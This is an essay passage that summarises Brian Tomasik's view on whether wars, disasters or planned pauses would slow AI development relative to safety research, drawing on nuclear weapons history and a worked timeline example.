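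Tomasik's main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States employed over 130,000 people in the Manhattan Project because it was at war and feared a German bomb. India began its weapons programme after a conflict with China, and Pakistan began its own after losing a war with India in 1971. He also thinks that advanced technology is more likely than democracy to return after a collapse, because military rivals force each other to adopt new technology but not to hold elections.

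A shared danger can also bring people together. Countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War, and Tomasik mentions a 1954 experiment in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp made peace when they had to solve problems together. But the United Nations' two strongest members still entered a nuclear arms race, which is closer to what Tomasik fears for AI.

The opposing view is that any delay gives researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI and governments more time to agree on rules. Anthropic gave similar reasons for its six-week delay. Tomasik accepts that a catastrophe might allow more time for reflection, but points out that a poorer and more frightened society would have fewer people free to think about distant risks. He considers the overall effect very unclear.

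Extra time helps only if safety work continues while the development of more capable AI slows down. Suppose transformative AI is four years away but safety researchers need six, so it would arrive two years too early. A two-year halt in chip deliveries might delay AI by 8 to 12 months. If safety research continued at full speed, AI would then arrive 12 to 16 months too early. If the halt delayed safety research and AI development equally, the gap would still be two years. Rapid catch-up growth afterwards could also leave researchers less time to study each new model before the next one appeared.

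A planned pause is more likely to help than a disaster of the same length, because companies that agreed to stop training larger models could keep their safety researchers working and give them the chips this freed up.
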